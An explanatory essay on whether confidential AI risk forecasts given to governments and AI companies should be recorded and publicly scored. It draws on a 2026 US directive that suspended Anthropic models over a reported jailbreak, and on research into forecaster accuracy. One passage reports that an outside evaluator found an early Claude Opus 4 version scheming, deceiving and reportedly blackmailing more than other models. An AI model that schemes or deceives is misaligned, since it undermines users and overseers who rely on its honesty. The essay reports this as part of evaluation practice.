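# Should private AI risk advice to governments and AI companies be publicly scored?

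## What private AI risk advice is and what scoring it would mean

Private AI risk advice consists of confidential judgments about AI's dangers or progress, given to a government or an AI company to guide its decisions. The advisers include government testers, evaluators on contract to a developer, intelligence analysts, and experts whom an official or a chief executive consults informally. Many of their judgments are predictions about what a model will be able to do in a year, how likely an attacker is to misuse it, or whether a safeguard will hold. Scoring the advice would mean recording these predictions and later measuring how close they came to what happened. Public scoring would also let outsiders see the scores.

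A case from the summer of 2026 gives an idea of the stakes. On 12 June, the AI company Anthropic received a US government export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack, but had received the evidence only verbally. Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities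 that were already known and that other public models could also find.

The warning seems to have started in a private company. Newsday, drawing on a later Anthropic blog post, traces it to cybersecurity researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic announced eighteen days after the directive that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 came back worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

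A judgment made in confidence took a widely used product off the market, and outsiders can't tell whether it was a good one. Almost the whole account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to downplay the danger. The reopening doesn't settle the question, since officials may have been right about the bypass in June and satisfied with the safeguards by July.

### Where the advice comes from

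Government AI institutes test models, often before release, and report to the developer. The UK government says the findings of its AI Security Institute (AISI) inform day-to-day dealings with AI companies and national security partners, and help companies decide about deployment. The American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. By then, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), five large developers had agreed to voluntary testing before release.

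The American centre has since stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told ABC News that it now reports informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relays reports that neither company would let AISI in London test its new models.

Evaluators from outside government also work under contract to the companies. Developers usually grant them access through custom agreements that the public rarely sees (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). A developer can have considerable influence over what is published and when.

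Intelligence agencies write classified estimates, and the public sees only related unclassified reports. One is ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the yearly report from the office that coordinates the American agencies. It has a section on AI and concentrates on threats during the next year. The agencies' analysts already work under a written standard for expressing probability, ICD 203.

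Personal advisers and briefings are the least formal channel and perhaps the quickest to have an effect. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the US government ahead of their launch in June 2026 and, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. Research groups also give advice. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, a British centre for AI policy research, records a growing number of requests for expert input from companies drafting safety policies and from government bodies.

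Finally, companies send confidential risk reports to regulators. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a company framework based on these rules (METR 2025). The developer compares its risk assessment with fixed risk tiers, checks how well its mitigations work, and only then decides whether to go ahead.

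Most of this advice is not binding. When a new OpenAI model reached the public in July, a White House official insisted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong to the companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) notes that AISI could not check the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the company had no obligation to listen to it anyway. The June directive is the major exception. The influence of non-binding advice depends on how much the client trusts the adviser, and clients currently have little basis for that trust beyond reputation.

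### What a score can apply to

Advice usually mixes different kinds of statements, and many of them cannot be scored. For example, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, assessed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Apollo found the model schemed and deceived more than any other leading model it had tested, and that Apollo advised against releasing that version inside or outside the company. Apollo also judged the model too weak to cause catastrophic harm by such scheming. Anthropic included the assessment in its *System Card* (2025) for the model and replied that the early version had a fault, not yet fixed, that made it obey harmful instructions too readily.

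The claim that the model schemed at a high rate in Apollo's tests is a finding about the present, so another team can check it by repeating the tests, without waiting for later events. "Do not release it" is a recommendation, and no later event can make it true or false. If a company ignores the advice and comes to no harm, that doesn't show the advice was wrong, just as getting home safely doesn't show that it was fine to drive drunk. The recommendation also depends on a value judgment about how much risk is too much, which scoring can't settle either.

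The exchange still implies a forecast. Apollo's advice makes most sense if the model, once released, would deceive people often enough to matter. Anthropic's reply makes most sense if a corrected version would do so far less. Either side could have put a number on its expectation, and someone could have checked it later.

The June dispute can be divided in the same way. Anthropic's main objection was a policy view, that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a commercial model. Officials presumably forecast that continued access would lead to serious harm, but the ban prevented anyone from testing that forecast. A more useful forecast would have addressed the point on which the two sides disagreed, such as by giving a probability that independent testers, given the same technique for 30 days, would find serious flaws that rival models miss.

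Even when people make forecasts, they tend to word them in ways that nobody can score. In its statement, Anthropic says universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards very broadly, are "likely" to turn up "eventually". That forecast has no deadline, so it can never be proved wrong. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* collects other examples, including warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI that their models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make bioweapons, and one from Google that Gemini could reach a critical level of cyber capability in the "next few months". Google's warning is better because it at least has a rough deadline. A company's written framework may not help. Some frameworks lack quantitative thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), so there is no agreed event to check for.

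A probability alone doesn't make advice scorable. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey of American officials on the odds that humans lose control of AI. Scoring an answer of "10%" would require a deadline and a definition of losing control.

An estimate by Luca Righetti, summarised in GovAI's report, comes much closer. He supposes that AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. On those assumptions, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The estimate includes an event, a period, a probability and a condition. Whether 12,000 expected deaths justify restricting a model is again a matter of values, and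 an adviser who is excellent at estimating the probability may have no special authority on that question.

### The vocabulary of scoring

A probability forecast gives the chance of a future event as a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%), such as "there is a 90% chance that an outside team will publish a universal jailbreak of this model by 31 December". Resolution means determining later, by rules fixed in advance, whether the event happened. In this example, the rules would have to state who counts as an outside team and how many kinds of forbidden request a method must unlock to count as universal.

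The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The scorer records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the stated probability, and squares the difference. Scores are averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. An adviser who puts 90% on an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not, so one miss at that confidence adds as much to her total as 81 hits. An adviser who puts 50% on everything scores 0.25 every time.

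A good Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Advisers are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose a ministry asks three advisers how likely each of the same ten dangerous capabilities is to appear in a released model within a year, and two of the ten appear.

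| Adviser | Probability given to each of the two that appear | Probability given to each of the eight that do not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Alarmed | 95% | 60% | 0.29 |
| Sharp | 90% | 10% | 0.01 |

The flat adviser is perfectly calibrated, because two in ten is 20%, but his forecasts are useless for deciding which capability to prepare for. He may only have repeated last year's rate. A simple rule like that makes a baseline forecast, which an adviser must beat to show skill. The alarmed adviser has perfect discrimination, because she put both real dangers at the top of her list, but she also rated eight others more likely than not, and none of them happened. She has the worst Brier score, though she will look like the better adviser if the minister remembers only that she warned about the two real dangers.

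Dismissing her would still be a mistake. A client who knew her record could learn to read her 60% as "probably not" and her 95% as an alarm, which would give him better information than the flat adviser could. He can make that correction only if somebody has kept the record. Ten questions are also far too few to separate skill from luck, and very rare events make this harder. In a year without an epidemic, an adviser who said 1.0% and an adviser who said 0.15% both score almost exactly zero.

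### Three questions inside "public scoring"

People who argue about public scoring are often arguing about different things, because the phrase covers three steps: keeping a complete, dated record of the forecasts, later scoring them against what happened, and deciding who sees the scores. Each step requires the one before it, but a client can stop after any of them.

The June directive fails the first test. The evidence Anthropic received was verbal, and officials have not published any estimate they may have written of how likely serious harm was. Briefings leave even less of a record. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor who co-leads a White House council of technology advisers, telling reporters that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created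 a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks is a critic, and he was recalling this two months later. A dated, written statement with a probability would have recorded what Amodei was predicting, if he was predicting anything.

An unscored record of advice may interest historians, but it doesn't help with the next decision. Scoring an incomplete record is worse, because an adviser who chooses which forecasts to submit will submit the good ones.

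A scheme can also record and score advisers' forecasts without publishing anything. An agency could seal each forecast on the day it arrives, score it when it comes due, and show the results only to the adviser and the official who relies on her. Advisers would get feedback and officials would know whom to believe, but citizens would not get the check on both groups that many supporters want public scoring to provide.

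Scores can also be published without the advice itself. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for safety audits, in which company boards and executives would receive the full report and outsiders would receive a summary or redacted version. A Brier score reveals much less than a summary. An attacker could not tell which safeguard had failed from an average score of 0.12 over sixty forecasts, but might get a hint from an average over three forecasts by a named adviser with one known client.

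Objections to public scoring often bear on only one of the three questions. The fear that scores will leak secrets, or push advisers to make safe but useless forecasts to protect their reputations, counts mainly against showing scores to outsiders, and keeping them sealed would largely address it. The complaint that AI risk is too vague or too distant to score applies to private scoring as well as public. The worry that advisers will stop writing memos and give their advice by phone is an objection to the record itself, and keeping the scores private would not necessarily remove it.

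## How accurate experts are when nobody keeps score

The case for scoring advice depends on the claim that experts whom nobody scores are less accurate than they believe and do not find out. The best evidence comes from political experts, military officers and intelligence analysts, who, like AI risk advisers, tell governments about dangers that may never happen. Some of this evidence strongly supports the claim, and some counts against it.

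### Political experts and their memories

People usually cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. Over two decades he asked them for the probabilities of events such as Quebec's secession from Canada. He collected 82,361 predictions, according to a press account that ayjay (2010) reproduced in *the dismal performance*. Tetlock scored the predictions only for research, and the experts took part anonymously, so a bad forecast had no consequences for them.

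*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that the experts Tetlock tested beat undergraduates but finished far behind the better statistical models, and that experience did not make them more accurate. Their typical error was overconfidence. Tetlock called experts who see the world through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many "foxes". When events went against them, foxes shifted their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes and hedgehogs by about 19%, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

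A smaller finding in the book matters more for designing a scoring scheme. When Tetlock asked experts to recall the probabilities they had given, their memories had shifted 10 to 15 points towards what had happened. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) gives the example of an analyst who said 60%. The analyst will probably remember saying 70% or more if the event happened, and may remember saying 50% if it did not. This hindsight bias doesn't require dishonesty, and it tends to grow with time.

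A ten-point drift in memory can make a bad forecasting record look good. Suppose an adviser gives 70% to each of ten events, and five of them happen. Her Brier score is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time, and she has shown no ability to tell which events were more likely. Later she remembers giving 80% to the events that happened and 60% to those that did not. Her remembered score is 0.20, which is better than 0.25, and she seems to have known which events were more likely. Even if she reviewed her performance honestly, she would see no reason to change how she makes forecasts.

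An adviser who remembers her past judgments as more accurate than they were doesn't recognize her errors. If she later tries a new method, she can't tell whether it helped, because she would be comparing its results with an inflated memory of her earlier ones. Her client has the same problem if he relies on her memory or his own.

Vague wording makes this worse. Lehner and colleagues suspect that analysts who write that something "might happen" later remember having meant "probably" if it happened and "probably not" if it didn't, though they did not test analysts' memories. Writing down the probability when making the forecast is enough to prevent both problems, and the record can stay private.

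### Professions that find out, and professions that don't

Some experts are very well calibrated, including weather forecasters and expert bridge players. Both groups get quick, clear results, and neither can easily explain away a miss. Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and bridge players learn within minutes whether they made the contract.

In a 1981 study that Lehner and colleagues cite, doctors who were 80% sure that a patient had pneumonia were right about 18% of the time. Mandel and Barnes point out that doctors also treat the patients they diagnose, and if a patient recovers, neither has much reason to ask whether the diagnosis was right, so practice may not correct such errors. Some doctors may also have given high estimates out of caution, since missing a real case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

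Long experience and regular review may not be enough either. Police investigators see many suspects and eventually learn how most cases end. Yet research summarised by Lehner and colleagues found that experienced interrogators were confident they could spot a liar but were no better at it than untrained students.

An AI risk adviser's work sometimes resembles a weather forecaster's and sometimes a doctor's. A forecast that outsiders will break a model's safeguards within 30 days can be checked quickly, as long as the developer leaves the safeguards alone. But if a warning leads the developer to withdraw the model, it can be hard to tell whether the warning was right, just as treatment can make it hard to tell whether a diagnosis was right. The comparison between professions is only suggestive, because bridge has fixed rules and a known deck, so feedback may not be the only reason its players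 are well calibrated.

### Two thousand officials and two minutes of training

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public set of probability judgments by national security officials, with 63,130 assessments from 1,894 officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most were military officers, and about a quarter were civilians from places such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. They were studying at four advanced colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States, which included the survey in their courses. More than 90% of most classes took part, so there is little risk that only the keen or the confident answered.

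Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A minority were forecasts, which Friedman scored later, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were very overconfident. Statements they called 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did have real knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled its value. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

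He also found a bias towards saying yes. For 280 questions, he gave half of a group one version and the other half its reverse. One half might judge how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram over a given period, and the other half how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should sum to about 100%, but they summed to 110%. So people may rate a particular danger as more likely just because someone asked about it. An official who asks an adviser "could this model help someone build a weapon?" should expect some of the same effect.

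The numerical format does not seem to explain the result, because when Friedman had some officials use words instead, statements they called "almost certain" were still false 32% of the time. The officials were more overconfident about forecasts than about present facts, though he warns that the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. Ordinary people recruited online for one version of the survey did about as badly as the officials, despite the officials' careers in national security and strong reasons to judge well. The officials had rarely had a chance to learn from feedback on their judgments, and Friedman reports that the idea of such feedback was new to every class.

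Friedman then tested whether warning officials about overconfidence would improve their scores. At the start of the survey, he showed a random group of 689 officials a short text and a graph explaining how overconfident earlier classes had been, and that nearly all their members would have scored better if they had been less certain. Officials spent two minutes on average reading it. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions. The first group's average Brier score was 0.274 and the second's was 0.291, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

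Because Friedman assigned the text at random, this is good evidence that it caused the improvement, but the improvement was small. Both groups still did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. The trained officials moved their answers closer to 50%, which accounted for 91% of the gain, so they had become more cautious but hardly any better at telling true statements from false ones. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the caution lasted. The colleges liked the training enough to build it into their core courses, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*.

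The gain came from showing officials the pooled, anonymous record of people like them before they answered. They did not see their own scores. Someone has to collect scores to build such a record, but this can be done without publicly identifying anyone.

The survey's main limit is that it measured quick intuitions. People put less effort into a questionnaire than into a real decision, and respondents could not consult a colleague or read a file. Friedman acknowledges this but argues that intuitions still matter, because first impressions anchor later analysis and officials often decide in a hurry. His argument is fair for phone calls and briefings, which make up a good part of AI risk advice, but it applies much less to a written assessment that a team has worked on for a month.

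### Analysts who did much better

The evidence on written assessments is more encouraging, and most of it comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes collected forecasts by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for senior Canadian officials. The forecasts came from real reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. Two outside experts judged whether the forecast events had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both judged.

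Of the 1,514 forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored, 94% fell on the right side of even odds. Analysts had put more than 50% on events that happened and less on events that did not. The average Brier score was 0.074. To see where it comes from, Mandel and Barnes split it into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

A forecast that gave every event the overall rate for the set would score 0.240, the variance. The analysts' discrimination lowered that score by 0.182, or 76% of the largest possible reduction, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Calibration error raised the analysts' score slightly.

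Most of that small penalty came from underconfidence, whereas Tetlock and Friedman found overconfidence. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they estimated. The analysts were most underconfident on the harder questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

Mandel and Barnes left about a third of the unit's eligible forecasts out of their main analysis. About 16% had no number, because the analyst had used words such as "could" or "might", and a fifth of the rest had unclear outcomes. Mandel and Barnes added the missing cases back in two separate checks, one treating the vague words as 50% and the other treating the unclear outcomes as partial or unknown. The score rose only to 0.097 and 0.090, so the exclusions don't explain the result. They do show that vague wording and unclear outcomes can make many forecasts hard to score.

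A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". Mandel and Barnes could convert only 2,013 of these into probabilities. Those forecasts showed very good calibration and discrimination, and were again underconfident. The follow-up also tested whether the analysts seemed skilled only because they had picked easy topics. If so, the near-certain forecasts should have discriminated best, but they discriminated worse than the others. The key judgments, which intelligence reports put at the front for senior readers, were as accurate as the rest.

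Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this research. They found the same accuracy and underconfidence whether or not analysts put numbers on their forecasts. But they also found that much of the accuracy is lost if readers decide for themselves what phrases like "very unlikely" mean. This seriously qualifies the 2014 result, because the numbers in that study were for internal use and the division removed them before sending the reports to officials. The score of 0.074 therefore describes probabilities that the officials never saw. An official who read "very unlikely" had to guess whether it meant 2% or 25%, when the analyst had meant 10%.

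Written analysis in the United States may also be better than the survey of officials suggests. Lehner and colleagues examined ten published products, two of them declassified National Intelligence Estimates (the formal joint judgments of the American agencies) and the rest from commercial publishers. Reviewers read each forecast and wrote down the probability it seemed to convey, and other experts who had not seen the forecasts judged what had happened. Of the 34 events that the text implied were 80% likely, 28 (82%) happened. Overall, the forecasts were only slightly overconfident. Lehner and colleagues had expected to find that analysts had an illusion of accuracy, and they wrote that the results did not fit their hypothesis at all. But they measured how accurate the documents were and did not ask the analysts what they remembered, so the study can't rule out that accurate forecasters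 also misremember their forecasts.

### What the Canadian analysts knew about the scoring

The Canadian analysts were working under observation, which weakens their results as evidence against the need for scoring. According to Mandel's 2014 article in Policy Options, his co-author, Alan Barnes, directed the division at the time. Barnes had introduced a fixed set of probability words, each with a numerical equivalent, and had the numbers recorded. Before he met Mandel, he was already tracking how the forecast events turned out, as quality control, and the study grew out of that.

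The analysts certainly knew about the numbers, since they first decided which of their judgments counted as forecasts, and a manager then reviewed those decisions. It is less clear whether they knew that Barnes was also recording outcomes, although it would have been odd for a director to hide that from a team of that size. Neither Mandel's article nor the 2014 study reports that anyone showed the analysts their results. The study suggests that their caution may be a sensible response to "the absence of systematic feedback".

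Of the three steps in public scoring, the division had taken the first and part of the second. It kept a dated record and its director checked outcomes, but the analysts apparently didn't learn their scores, and the public didn't either. At most, the study shows that a small team can forecast very well with a private record, a demanding manager and no published scores, which would count against the view that publication is essential. It can't show how experts perform when nobody keeps a record.

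Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were underconfident because they had to defend each assessment to managers and sceptical readers, and a confident mistake could hurt them. Feedback could have shown them that they could be more confident. Experience alone did not teach them this. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but they were about as underconfident.

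If analysts in the follow-up research who attached no numbers were just as accurate, recording numbers was probably not what made Barnes's division accurate. Its demanding readers or the kind of question it handled may have mattered more.

### Learning without a scorecard

The American estimates on nuclear proliferation are the best example of unscored experts who improved. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, studied 199 testable judgments about whether other countries intended to get nuclear weapons, all from National Intelligence Estimates of 1957 to 1966. Close to 80% were correct overall, but accuracy was low at first. According to Miller's online appendix, it was 38.9% in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 91.7% in 1960, and it stayed above 80% in the next two estimates.

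The early problem was overconfidence, as a comparison of the stated probabilities with the outcomes makes plain.

| Probability attached to the judgment | Share that proved true, 1957–58 | Share that proved true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% (of 17) | 76% (of 33) |
| 95% | 80% (of 5) | 82% (of 11) |
| 100% | 43% (of 14) | 94% (of 31) |

In the 1950s, the analysts wrongly expected West Germany to seek nuclear weapons, either its own or as part of an independent European force. By 1960 they had worked out why it probably would not, with reasons including domestic opposition and worry about how the Soviet Union would react. For the countries that American intelligence had singled out as targets in 1958, the analysts' Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.520 to 0.065. A baseline forecast that used the average rate for the period would have scored between 0.23 and 0.25 both times.

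Miller attributes the jump in accuracy to learning from early failures, and he checked several other explanations. New staff don't seem to account for it, at least at the top, since 8 of the 13 people on the supervising board in 1957 were still there in 1958, as were 8 in 1960. Spy satellites arrived in 1959, but they mostly photographed countries other than those on which the estimates improved. The analysts hadn't become vaguer either, because the share of judgments too vague to test was, if anything, slightly higher in the 1950s.

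The analysts of 1960 learned without anyone calculating their accuracy. Abbot Smith, a CIA estimator, wrote in 1969 that he had once tried to score the National Intelligence Estimates and that it "proved to be impossible", partly because they contained at least 25,000 judgments (CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*). The analysts also couldn't have waited for final results, because the estimates looked ten years ahead by default. Presumably they noticed that countries they had expected to start weapons programmes were showing no sign of it.

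This is evidence that experts can correct themselves without scores, though it has weaknesses. Only 43 of the judgments date from 1957 and 1958, and the same countries recur (West Germany and Japan account for 20 each over the whole period). A single change of mind about how allies of the United States behave could have corrected many judgments at once. The analysts could also look back at written estimates that stated their predictions in plain words, so they had less room to misremember what they had predicted than someone who had given the advice by phone.

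### Why the results don't line up

*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), a reply to the Canadian study, explains that ranking these groups doesn't show what the best one did differently, because they differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Usual time until the answer is known | Who was checking | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock 2005 | Often five years or more | Researchers, anonymously | Overconfidence |
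| Friedman | Mostly none: the facts already existed | Researchers, who gave officials their results afterwards | Overconfidence |
| Mandel and Barnes | Under a year for 96% of forecasts | Managers and clients, with the director recording outcomes | Underconfidence |
| Miller | Ten years by default | Superiors and clients, without scores | Overconfidence, then much less |

Any of these differences might explain the results. Tetlock and Mellers emphasize the short deadlines and the accountability in the Canadian case. They add that comparisons between studies become "deeply problematic" when the questions differ in difficulty. A forecaster in Phoenix, where the weather hardly changes, will get a better Brier score than an equally skilled one in St Louis. The Canadian analysts could answer more than half of their questions almost perfectly. Mandel and Barnes had experts label each forecast as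 easier or harder, but the experts did so after the events, when most things look easier. Tetlock and Mellers also ask what the "harder" forecasts were harder than. The 2017 test of easy topics doesn't fully answer this objection, because it compared Canadian forecasts with one another, and all of them could have been easier than Tetlock's.

How far ahead experts forecast doesn't fully explain their accuracy either. Miller's analysts looked ten years ahead and did well in the end. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), a later paper on Tetlock's website, says that his 2005 book had no data bearing directly on whether forecasts beyond three to five years are futile. Another American study, Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), compared analysts' reports with a prediction market and found the reports overconfident on some subjects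 and underconfident on others, as Friedman notes.

To show that scoring itself makes experts more accurate, a study has to give comparable people the same questions and score only a randomly chosen group of the people. None of the four studies did that. Friedman's experiment came closest, but it tested the effect of a warning based on other people's scores.

The disagreement between the studies shows how risky it is to correct an adviser whose record nobody has. Friedman advises officials to treat a "likely" judgment as closer to 60% than to 90%, whether it is their own or someone else's. That is good advice for the officials he surveyed. Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts they studied needed the opposite correction. A reader should take those analysts' 75% as 90%, and their 90% as close to certain. A minister who applied Friedman's rule to the Canadian reports would have heavily discounted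 some of the best forecasts on record.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that repeatedly warning analysts about overconfidence will simply make them underconfident and their advice less useful. Friedman's two-minute text worked by making people more cautious, which his officials needed, but it would probably have made the Canadian analysts' judgments worse. Nobody yet knows which group AI risk advisers resemble, and the answer may well differ from one adviser to the next.

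## What changes when forecasters are scored

The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, ran an experiment that came much closer to isolating the effect of scoring. The team was one of five competing to predict world events in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In the tournament's fourth year, the team tested what forecasters should be held accountable for.

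### Ten months of scores

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues asked 1,850 volunteers up to 137 questions between August 2014 and June 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. The volunteers gave probabilities and written reasons, and could revise them until the question closed. Most were American men, and nearly all had degrees.

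Everyone in the main experiment first took 90 minutes of online training in probability and political analysis. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to one of three rules. Under outcome accountability, forecasters were judged only on whether they were right. They received a Brier score and their rank whenever a question resolved, about three times a month. Under process accountability, they were judged on how they reached their forecasts. A hybrid group was judged on both equally.

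Forecasters in the process group received a score once a month. Half of it depended on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and citing sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the group's written reasons without knowing who wrote them. Chang and colleagues assured the group that bad luck on a question would not lower their scores.

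To compare the groups, Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts on every question and scored the averages. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, it is double the ordinary Brier score, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.50.

| Where | What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
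|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Main experiment | Accuracy and reasoning | 0.297 |
| Main experiment | Reasoning | 0.330 |
| Separate online competition | Accuracy | 0.282 |
| Separate online competition | Nothing | 0.411 |

In the online competition, the scored group's error was almost a third lower than the unscored group's, a difference of about half the standard deviation of scores across questions (Cohen's d = 0.49). This comparison is weaker evidence than the size of the difference suggests. The competition recruited people through press coverage and asked less of them on entry, and Chang and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they assigned people to the two groups at random.

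The scored group in that competition also had about 15 minutes of training, while the unscored group had none. Training is unlikely to explain the gap, because Chang and colleagues found that trained and untrained forecasters did about equally well (0.277 and 0.269) when all were held accountable for accuracy. But if the assignment wasn't random, the scored group may have contained better forecasters. Even if it was random, the unscored group received no feedback, so the gain could have come from learning the answers rather than from the scores.

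The main experiment is firmer evidence because forecasters were randomly assigned to the two rules. The outcome group had 16% less error than the process group (d = 0.23). Process forecasters also learned how their questions turned out, so access to the answers can't explain the difference. They did not see their Brier scores until the season ended. A ministry that checks how its advisers' forecasts turned out but never scores them would leave those advisers in much the same position.

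The gain for a single forecaster was much smaller. Individuals in the process group scored 0.018 worse than those in the outcome group, a difference that is barely statistically significant and disappears when Chang and colleagues measure errors without squaring them. A minister who relies on one adviser should expect something closer to this smaller gain, which is about 0.01 on the ordinary Brier scale. Friedman's officials gained more from two minutes of reading about overconfidence, though they had far more room to improve.

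Individuals in the outcome and process groups did equally well on the season's early questions, but by the end the outcome group was ahead by about 0.04. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the gap would grow. They argue that guidelines give people a safe routine, whereas people who answer for results have more reason to drop a routine that isn't working. The guidelines seem to have been sound, since forecasters who reported using them more were more accurate under every rule. Another possible explanation for the growing gap is that the outcome group heard more often how well it was doing.

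Scoring the volunteers on accuracy did not make them quit either. About 85% of the outcome forecasters stayed in the tournament, compared with about 80% of the process forecasters. But the volunteers' careers were not at stake, and a professional adviser might find a bad score harder to ignore.

### What the process group did better

Officials need reasons as well as probabilities, and forecasters held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive explanations. Chang and colleagues showed the explanations to other forecasters and recorded whether those readers changed their own forecasts. Explanations from the process group changed readers' forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation.

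The process group's reasons persuaded readers more often, but each persuaded reader gained no more than one persuaded by the outcome group. If 85% of changed forecasts improve in every group, a thousand readings of process explanations would produce about 90 better forecasts and 16 worse ones, compared with about 70 better and 12 worse for outcome explanations. An official would learn more from the process group overall, provided that persuasive reasons are usually good ones, as they were here.

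The hybrid rule, which holds forecasters accountable equally for accuracy and reasoning, looks like the best choice for an adviser. Forecasters under this rule were about as accurate individually as those accountable for accuracy alone, and almost as persuasive as those accountable for reasoning alone. Chang and colleagues tested only an equal split, so nobody knows whether another mix would do better.

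### Training, teams and tracking

The Good Judgment Project had earlier tested three other ways to improve forecasts: training people, having them work in teams, and tracking, which meant grouping the best forecasters together. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report the results in *Superforecasting* (2015). A tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year. Teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. The project then put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, together in teams, where they became about 50% more accurate the next year.

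These gains are larger than those individual forecasters in the 2014 experiment got from being held accountable for accuracy. That experiment also had teams of 13 people, and Chang and colleagues found that being on a team improved an individual's Brier score by 0.028, while the difference between outcome and process accountability was 0.018. A scheme that scored advisers but kept them from discussing their forecasts might therefore lose more accuracy than it gained.

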